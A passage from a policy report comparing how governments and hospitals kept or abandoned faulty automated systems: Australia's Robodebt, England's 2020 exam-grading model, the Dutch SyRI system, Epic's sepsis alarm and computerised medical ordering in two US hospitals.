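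A smaller gap does not prove that individual decisions were better, since staff may have dismissed some reports that deserved an investigation. Staff corrections also help keep the tool in use, because the county can answer complaints about the algorithm by pointing to the people who overrule it.

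## Automated benefit debts in Australia and exam grades in England

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used software to calculate debts and send them out, and the people who received them had to prove them wrong. In Allegheny County, by contrast, call screeners can overrule a score before it affects a family. Newspapers exposed errors in the Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, within months of its launch, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. In August 2020, England's government took four days to abandon an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades.

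### How averaging invented debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the earnings people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was a reason to investigate. Compliance officers chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if that didn't settle the matter, required their employers to supply exact pay records.

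Robodebt treated the tax office's income figure as proof of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, described the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If someone did not answer the department's letter, or could not explain the mismatch with its records, the software spread the reported income evenly over the period the employer had given. Employers could give the whole financial year as that period.

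Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. The year's income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that recipients lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above A$100 a fortnight. The software applies the A$1,000 average to each fortnight on benefit, so it calculates an overpayment of half of A$900, or A$450, each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring this one to A$6,435.

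Officials had sometimes used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement. It gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year, but people on benefits often don't have one. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, points to students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

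Before the scheme started, an internal analysis in 2014 compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to an official summary of the commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released under freedom-of-information law. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department could not have believed that the method was accurate. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, so averaging would clearly become the usual method rather than a last resort. By late January 2017 the department had used it to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

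### What the recipients had to do

The department asked people for payslips from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the amount.

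Some people logged in and confirmed the income figure because it was correct for the year. Nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

Many recipients could not reconstruct the calculation, so, like the defendants in Chicago's video bail hearings, they could not see the error in their own case. They also had reasons to stay quiet. Ministers associated benefit recipients with fraud, and when people complained in public, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, responded in the media using information about recipients. The commission called this an abuse of power.

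### Warnings from 2014 to 2018

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for benefit law and policy, advised in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation, the law journal LSJ reported. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing that noted that the law needed to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later left out averaging and stated that no new law was needed.

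In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had previously done that many reviews in a year. By January 2017 the press and social media were full of reports of wrong debts, including one about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had already written to the minister to explain why averaging produced false debts. The commission considered that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at this point.

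The department chose to repair the scheme instead. In February 2017 it renamed the scheme and required staff to complete a manual step before the software averaged anyone's income. It also paused averaging until August for people who had received a first letter but not finished their review. These changes made the system easier to use but kept the two features critics objected to most, averaging and the burden of proof.

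Each body that might have stopped the scheme had a reason not to, or lacked the facts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked both departments whether averaging was legal. Officials gave him a weak new legal opinion that supported averaging, and when he pressed for the 2014 advice, they falsely told him that the scheme had changed since. His April 2017 report accepted that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. Ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years, so the failed investigation probably left recipients worse off than if there had been none.

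People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, made the first of five rulings that the debts had no legal basis. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records that Bill Shorten, a minister in the later Labor government, cited the Royal Commission when he told parliament that the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases. Shorten was a political opponent of the scheme's creators, but the commission's overview also describes a department that fixed each case it lost and otherwise ignored the ruling.

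The department never appealed. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, but it would have published a decision on appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's conclusion that the Department of Social Services was thereby "shielded from the adverse publicity". Giving in to one person at a time cost a few thousand dollars, while losing an appeal in public could have ended the scheme.

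In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Officials never asked for a final version.

### Why the department did not stop

The department could have gone back to checking files by hand, but that method handled 20,000 files a year. The government had promised savings that depended on checking hundreds of thousands, and had already included those savings in its budgets. Anyone who stopped the scheme would have had to explain the shortfall, and the commission found that the focus on savings meant that stopping "was never an option".

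According to the royal commission's figures, reported in AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the government planned to save A$4.7 billion through the scheme but saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million. Officials had realised well before 2019 that they would miss the target. Pierson's point that the performance of public bodies is hard to observe applies only partly here, because the department could see that the scheme was falling short and continued it.

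Stopping the scheme would also have exposed the officials who had kept averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, because calling averaging unlawful would have raised the question of what they had known. The longer the scheme ran, the more people it harmed and the more damaging an admission became, so this path dependence had little to do with computers.

### The court case and the stop

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. A judgment would have been public, and the department could not have treated it as applying to only one person. In March, government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove Masterton owed anything. The department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who replied in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without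 evidence of steady earnings over the same period.

The government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that the averaged data could not support the debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister for government services, Stuart Robert, announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. He later claimed credit for ending the scheme promptly. The commission gave more of the credit to Renée Leon, who ran the department, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Leon had taken over after the scheme's launch, which fits the finding of Kuipers and colleagues that newcomers are more willing to end what others began, although she had been in the post for about two years by then.

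The decision was a rollback under this report's definitions, because the department went back to requiring other evidence before it raised a debt. It continued to match data with the tax office.

### The bill

Recipients began a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose, and the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt that relied on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off A$1.751 billion that it had not yet collected. In November 2020 it settled the class action for a further A$112 million.

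The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, who led it, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and described dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. The commission made 57 recommendations. One was that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions that matter for social security law, so that a department could no longer lose cases repeatedly without the public knowing. The commission also recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

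The commission had also obtained documents that the recipients' lawyers never received during the class action. According to a timeline copied by the blog North Coast Voices, the lawyers appealed against their own settlement in September 2024 to add the claim that officials had knowingly acted unlawfully. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved an additional A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million will go to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In late August, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company financing the case had appealed. In September parliament passed a law on the payments, according to OPAX's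 *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government had proposed it to keep the compensation from counting as income and reducing people's benefits.

Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and reported in March 2026. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials at the other department while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC cleared the other four. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions to its investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

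### England's exam grades, August 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved, and for a ranking of the school's students in each subject. Because teachers' predictions tend to be generous and Ofqual wanted grades to be worth about as much as in earlier years, its model relied mainly on the ranking.

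The model started from the school's results in the same subject over the previous three years, adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. Suppose a school has 20 students in a subject, and its past results imply two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The teachers predicted three As, seven Bs and ten Cs. The student ranked third drops from an A to a B, the ninth and tenth drop from B to C, and the last four drop from C to D. Seven of the 20 lose a grade. Working harder could not have earned the class more As, because the number was fixed before anyone looked at their work. Outstanding students at schools with poor past results were in the worst position.

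Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, since one or two students can change them a lot. For classes of about five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, and for classes of up to about 15 it mixed them with the model's. Small classes therefore benefited more from generous grading by teachers. Private schools have more small classes than state schools, and their share of top grades rose more. The exception had a sound statistical reason, but it looked like a reward for paying fees.

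Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered a large minority of the teachers' grades. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days earlier, a week after publishing its own results. Ministers in London first tried to fix the problem by promising that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on Saturday and withdrew them within hours. Students protested outside the education department. On Monday 17 August Ofqual and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that every student would get the teachers' grade, or the model's if that was higher.

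The reversal raised grades far above those of earlier years, and many more students met their university offers than the universities had planned for. But the resulting problems affected universities and later applicants, who weren't protesting. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, it used teachers' grades without a model.

### Why one took years and the other days

Publicity can't explain the difference, because Robodebt was a national scandal by January 2017. But the two groups of victims were in very different positions. Robodebt letters reached people one at a time, and each person had to find old payslips to learn whether the debt was false. England's students all got their grades on the same morning and could soon compare them with the grades their teachers had submitted. Their schools, parents and members of parliament were involved by lunchtime. Students could see how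 much the model had lowered their grades without proving anything about the model itself. If ministers had waited a month, the university places would have been filled.

The two governments also had different fallbacks. Ofqual already held a teacher's grade for every student, so switching cost the government almost nothing at the time and could be done for everyone at once. Australia's manual checks were slow, and returning to them meant giving up the promised savings. English ministers could also blame a model used once, in an emergency, and nobody had to admit to years of breaking the law.

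The two cases differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The failed mock-exam appeals suggest that having a fallback ready mattered a lot. England's government, like Australia's, first tried to repair its system, but it gave up when the repair proved harder than using the grades it already had.

In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI combined records from several government agencies to pick out people to investigate for benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities kept its risk model secret. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued over the law that authorised SyRI instead of contesting individual cases. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system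 worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. The Dutch claimants could use secrecy as an argument against the system, whereas in Australia it had protected averaging for years because recipients had to show that their own debt was wrong. The ruling did not forbid fraud scoring as such, so a more open system under a better law might survive the same challenge.

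## The Epic sepsis model in American hospitals

Unlike the English students, who could see on results day what the model had done to their grades, a hospital patient can't tell when software has failed to warn a doctor. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals had missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The alarm's maker, Epic Systems, released a new version in 2022, but in May 2025 most of the organisations using the alarm still had the old one.

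### How the alarm reached hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the body's organs start to fail. It affects about 1.7 million American adults a year and kills about 270,000 of them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses.

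Epic sells electronic health records, the software in which hospital staff write notes, order tests and read results. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's. Researchers had built many sepsis models that hospitals never adopted. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that hospitals used models from record vendors instead, because the vendors could put an alarm inside software that staff already used.

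Epic does not charge for its sepsis model. It also ran an "honor roll" that paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Hospitals on the honor roll had to have a sepsis model, though it could be another company's or their own.

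The first version combines a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic set the weight of each entry using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Epic suggested between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. The Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the model before hospitals used it, and hospitals had no duty to report failures to a central body.

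### What the Michigan researchers counted

Researchers judge an alarm like this by three measures:

- Discrimination is the AUC again, as for bail scores: here, the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm sounds.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that concern a patient who develops sepsis.

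The Michigan team examined 38,455 admissions of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7% of the admissions involved sepsis. Scaled down to 1,000 admissions, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity was therefore 22 of 66, or 33%, and positive predictive value was 22 of 181, or 12%. Staff had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Counting correct answers would be misleading, because an alarm that never sounded would be correct in 934 of 1,000 cases, while this one was correct in 797. Discrimination, or how well the model separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short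 among Michigan Medicine patients*.

An alarm is most useful when staff have not yet noticed the problem. The Epic alarm sounded for 183 sepsis patients who did not get antibiotics within three hours of onset. Pew Charitable Trusts and others describe them as 7% of the patients treated late, but they are 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. The alarm missed 1,709 cases, and about 40% of those patients, or roughly 680, also went without timely antibiotics. So it caught about one in five of the patients treated late. But it sounded in 6,971 admissions overall, or 38 for each of the 183 late-treated patients it caught.

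Epic used the same number in its defence, arguing that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also objected that Michigan's threshold was too low for ordinary wards and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than two thirds of the cases. It could not have improved the discrimination figure, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

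### The argument over what counts as sepsis

Epic had a better argument about definitions. It had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and defined onset as the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria based on those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, according to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but he thought billing codes too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients.

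In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic pointed out that sepsis has no universally accepted definition, and that the current international definition, Sepsis-3, did not exist when it developed the model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, after the period covered by Epic's training data but before hospitals began using the model.

The choice of sepsis definition changes the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's second version on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Discrimination was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. This difference could explain part of the gap between Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's 0.76.

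But a model can predict which patients doctors will treat for sepsis without giving doctors new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 Michigan admissions. They recalculated the model's accuracy several times, excluding scores produced after various signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

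| Scores included | Discrimination | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection. If those orders raise a patient's score, the model will look accurate over the whole stay even though the score partly reflects the doctors' suspicion, a problem researchers call label leakage. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria, so a model that relies on such signs usually flags sepsis too late.

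The lowest figure may slightly understate the model's performance. The record contained fewer orders at that stage, so the model had less data. The evaluation also used each admission's highest score, and patients who were treated early had less time to reach a high one. Even so, a model with a discrimination of 0.53 before the first blood culture can give few useful warnings.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic responded by citing research showing 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues note that the 44% came from a before-and-after study that identified sepsis patients by billing codes. A hospital that launches a sepsis campaign may start to recognise milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if the alarm prevents no deaths.

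Better evidence comes from one hospital's emergency department, which randomly assigned about 600 patients to usual care with or without the alarm. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, written by someone involved, says that after five months it seemed unethical to withhold the alarm from anyone. The hospital had also studied every step of its response to sepsis, so its result may not carry over to hospitals that only switched the alarm on.

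### Pauses, retuning and a second version

The University of Michigan's hospital had already paused the model's alerts in April 2020, a year before its researchers published their study. It did so three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found the same surge elsewhere. Between the third week before the first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the increase does not necessarily mean the alerts became less accurate.

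Michigan, which had done the most to document the model's failure, later turned the alarm back on and then updated it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan was using the first version for live alerts before it changed to the second in November 2024.

Some hospitals gave up on the Epic sepsis model. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026) reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, though nobody appears to have counted how many hospitals turned them off. Others refined the model and reported benefits for patients, but this took at least a year.

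Epic says it began work on the second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. If so, publicity about the study did not prompt the repair. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents that recommended training the new model on each hospital's own data before using it. The new version uses the Sepsis-3 definition and replaces the single weighted sum with a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

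Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version of the model. In 2021 Epic counted 170 customers using the model. In May 2025 it counted 125 organisations on the first version and 78 on the second. If none appears twice, that makes 203, about a fifth more than in 2021, after a widely reported failure and four years of criticism. By August the second version had reached 95 organisations, which run 731 hospitals, but more than 100 were still on the first.

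These figures come from the vendor, and they count an organisation as a user even if its staff ignore every alert. Some of the growth may also come from new customers for Epic's record system. The delay in switching is easier to explain, because the first version works as delivered, while Mass General Brigham, the health system that Dutta and colleagues studied, had to match its data to the second version's inputs and train it on about 250,000 encounters. A small hospital may not have enough staff or patients to do this.

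### How much better the second version is

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran unseen in the background. The new version's discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the new version's positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

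These settings would still produce many false alarms. For every 1,000 visits at Michigan, there would be about 163 false alarms, and the alarm would catch about 25 of 41 sepsis cases. For every 1,000 admissions in the 2021 study, there were 159 false alarms, and the alarm caught 22 of 66 cases. The comparison is rough because the later study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency visits. The later study also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, patients who met the criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage.

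Mass General Brigham tested the second version without showing the scores to clinicians, before deciding whether to use it. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Accuracy held up when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis. The new version therefore still seems to depend on doctors' suspicions, but much less than the old one did.

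Neither study measured whether the second version saves lives. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with 2.3 million patients in total. It found that the sepsis model's average discrimination was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also performed worse than the company had reported.

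The sepsis average comes from only three studies, two of which covered Michigan patients from overlapping periods, and it leaves out a study that found 0.83. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the research concerned its first-generation models. All three sepsis studies examined that generation, but more than 100 organisations were still using it in 2025.

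### Why few hospitals removed it

A hospital can easily switch the alarm off, as Michigan did in 2020, but it still has to look for sepsis. International treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening, and Medicare judges hospitals by a quality measure that rewards early treatment. By the time of the four-site study, the health systems couldn't run both versions silently side by side because, as Wong and colleagues wrote, they "were dependent on these models for clinical care".

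The obvious fallback was an older alert based on simple rules, such as a count of abnormal vital signs and blood results. The 2023 research that Becker's Hospital Review describes compared the first version of Epic's model with two such rules. Epic's model was more accurate at high thresholds, but it missed more cases and warned later. A dissatisfied hospital could return to the rules, but it would still have an imperfect alert. This would count as a rollback under this report's definitions, though patients and reporters would hardly notice it.

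Staff can also ignore the alarm, much as judges in Kentucky stopped following their risk score. Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, described a patient with lung disease whose record prompted staff two or three times a day to consider whether he had sepsis, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). He thought the repeated prompts distressed nurses, who wondered whether they were failing the patient. But the prompts did not stop anyone from working, whereas a fault in the drug-ordering system can delay treatment for a whole ward.

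Missed cases put even less pressure on hospitals. When the alarm doesn't go off, a family has no event to complain about, and the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the alarm missed. For the rest, it would be hard to prove that an alarm would have changed the outcome, especially because sepsis can often be confirmed only in hindsight.

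In Chicago's bail court, researchers estimated how much video hearings harmed defendants, and lawyers were ready to use that estimate. The Michigan researchers measured how well the Epic model ranked patients, so hospital managers never had an estimate of how many people it had harmed. Each hospital also decided for itself whether to keep using the model, and no regulator had approved it, so there was no approval to withdraw.

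### How many hospitals test their models

Michigan and Mass General Brigham have researchers who can check a vendor's figures, but many hospitals don't. A study of 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey, described by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, found that about 65% used predictive models. Of these, 79% had models from the vendor of their record system, according to MedTech Dive. Only 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test.

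The 2024 figures look better. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a report from the federal office for health technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% had evaluated accuracy and 79% had monitored a model after introducing it, according to Healthcare Dive. But fewer had done so for all or most of their models, so a hospital that checked its scheduling software but never its sepsis alarm would count as having evaluated its AI. The improvement is uncertain because the two surveys may have used different questions. The share of hospitals using such models was higher in 2024 than in 2023, so the surveys show no sign of a sector slowdown after the sepsis study.

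Half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals. The first version of the sepsis model may suit these hospitals better than those where its faults were found. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, reports a study of nine hospitals in which the model performed worst where sepsis was common and patients had several illnesses or cancer. The model's discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals. The researchers suggested that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

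## Computerised medical orders in two hospitals

Doctors must use ordering software for every drug and test, so they can't ignore it as they can a sepsis alarm they distrust. In October 2002 two American hospitals replaced handwritten orders with such software. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles switched its system off after three months because its doctors objected. The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh kept its system, although researchers there later found that the death rate among children transferred from other hospitals had risen from 2.80% to 6.57%.

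With computerised physician order entry (CPOE), a doctor types an order, and the software checks the dose, warns about dangerous drug combinations and passes the order on. A 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine estimated that avoidable errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year, and a Californian law passed in 2000 required hospitals to adopt plans for cutting medication errors by 2005.

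### Three months at Cedars-Sinai

Before Cedars-Sinai computerised its medical orders, doctors scribbled them in shorthand and nurses worked out what they meant. *Cedars-Sinai Doctors Cling to Pen and Paper* (Connolly, Washington Post, 2005) describes a veteran physician who had for decades prescribed ten times the proper dose of one drug. A nurse corrected it each time. When the new software flagged the dose, he thought the computer was wrong.

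The old method was dangerous, but it also relied on nurses' judgement, which the software could not replace. A doctor who misspelled the laxative Dulcolax by a letter or two could not order it. The software calculated a dose of 928 milligrams for the antibiotic vancomycin. Pharmacies supply the drug in multiples of 250 milligrams, so an infectious disease specialist typed in 1 gram, and the software rejected the order. Andrew Wachtel, a lung specialist, said that orders for a new patient had taken him three minutes at the bedside and now took 30 to 40 minutes at a computer. One of his colleagues disputed such figures and timed doctors with a stopwatch to prove them wrong.

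Warnings appeared so often that doctors struggled to pick out the important ones. Michael Shabot, a surgeon who ran the hospital's information services, pointed out that doctors had backed out of 35% of the orders that set off a warning. Some of those orders were probably dangerous, but the figure would also include any sensible orders that doctors gave up on in frustration.

The evidence that the system harmed patients was thin. Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003) mentions a heart patient who went without his pills until he told a nurse, and a baby who got a local anaesthetic a day early. Hospital officials denied that the system threatened safety but agreed it was slow and hard to use. In January 2003 more than 400 doctors voted to urge the hospital to halt the system until the problems were fixed, and the hospital suspended it.

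The pause turned into a rollback. The hospital asked its technology department for a new plan and considered other systems, but in January 2004 the board put doctors' electronic ordering on hold until at least 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*. Cedars-Sinai gave up only the part that required doctors to type, and went on automating admissions and the orders that nursing units send to other departments. In March 2005 it was using extra staff to double- and triple-check paper orders. It eventually returned to electronic ordering, with commercial software instead of its own.

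### What changed in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh hospital bought its system, PowerOrder, from Cerner, one of the largest suppliers. According to *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), the hospital launched the software on all its wards in six days, three months after training its staff.

The most detailed accounts of what slowed care are about children arriving from other hospitals, who often needed several drugs at once. Joseph Carcillo, a critical care doctor at the hospital, described the new routine in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*. *CODE PINK* (The Hospitalist, 2006) and *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) describe further steps.

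| Step | Handwritten orders | Computerised orders |
|---|---|---|
| Starting treatment | Staff ordered drugs and tests while the child was still travelling | Staff had to wait until the child had arrived and was in the admissions system |
| Entering an order | A few seconds | Several minutes, with 10 to 20 clicks for a child entering intensive care |
| Adding another drug | The doctor wrote another order | The doctor sometimes had to wait, because the record locked while a pharmacist was using it |
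| Getting the drug | A nurse could prepare it at once from a dispensing machine nearby | A nurse activated the order, a pharmacist reviewed it, and the drug came from the central pharmacy |

Each check could prevent a mistake, but for a child in shock the delay could be more dangerous than the mistakes. The computers also froze at times, and entering orders took doctors and nurses away from the bedside.

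### The study of deaths

Han, Carcillo and colleagues had expected the software to save lives. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (2005) covers all 1,942 children transferred to the hospital and admitted between October 2001 and March 2003. In the 13 months before the launch, 39 of 1,394 died. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died. At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died, about 21 fewer than did.

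Sicker children might explain such a rise, so the researchers adjusted for other predictors of death, such as shock and coma. The odds of dying after the launch were still 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55), while the unadjusted figure works out at about 2.4. The children who came after the launch therefore do not seem to have been sicker in the ways that Han and colleagues measured.

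Cerner objected to the timing. James Fackler, its director of critical care, told United Press International that deaths in children's intensive care vary with the season, and that a rate of 7% over six months is often followed by one of 1% or 2% (*UPI picks up on pitfalls of bad clinical computing*, 2005). The five months after the launch did run from autumn to spring, but Han and colleagues also compared them with the same five months a year earlier and still found a rise. That comparison accounts for ordinary seasonal change, but not for the possibility of one unusually bad winter.

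The more important reply came from doctors and researchers who specialise in medical computing. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, list five changes that the hospital made together: computerised ordering, the ban on orders before patients arrived, the move of drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to the central one, the greater distance between doctors and nurses while they dealt with orders, and new staff roles. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"*, also stress workflow and organisation, and say that such problems are far from unique to Pittsburgh. Their co-author Shabot had been in charge of information services at Cedars-Sinai.

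These critics are probably right that software alone did not cause the deaths. Han and colleagues had said that their design could not establish cause and effect, and had described most of the same changes. But whether the fault lay in the program or in how the hospital had set it up matters more to another hospital choosing a system than it did to Pittsburgh in the winter of 2002. Either way, going back to paper would have let staff order drugs before a child arrived.

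### The same software elsewhere

Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same Cerner system in 2003. Its leaders first worked with colleagues in Pittsburgh to find out what had gone wrong there. They prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in intensive care deaths over the next 13 months.

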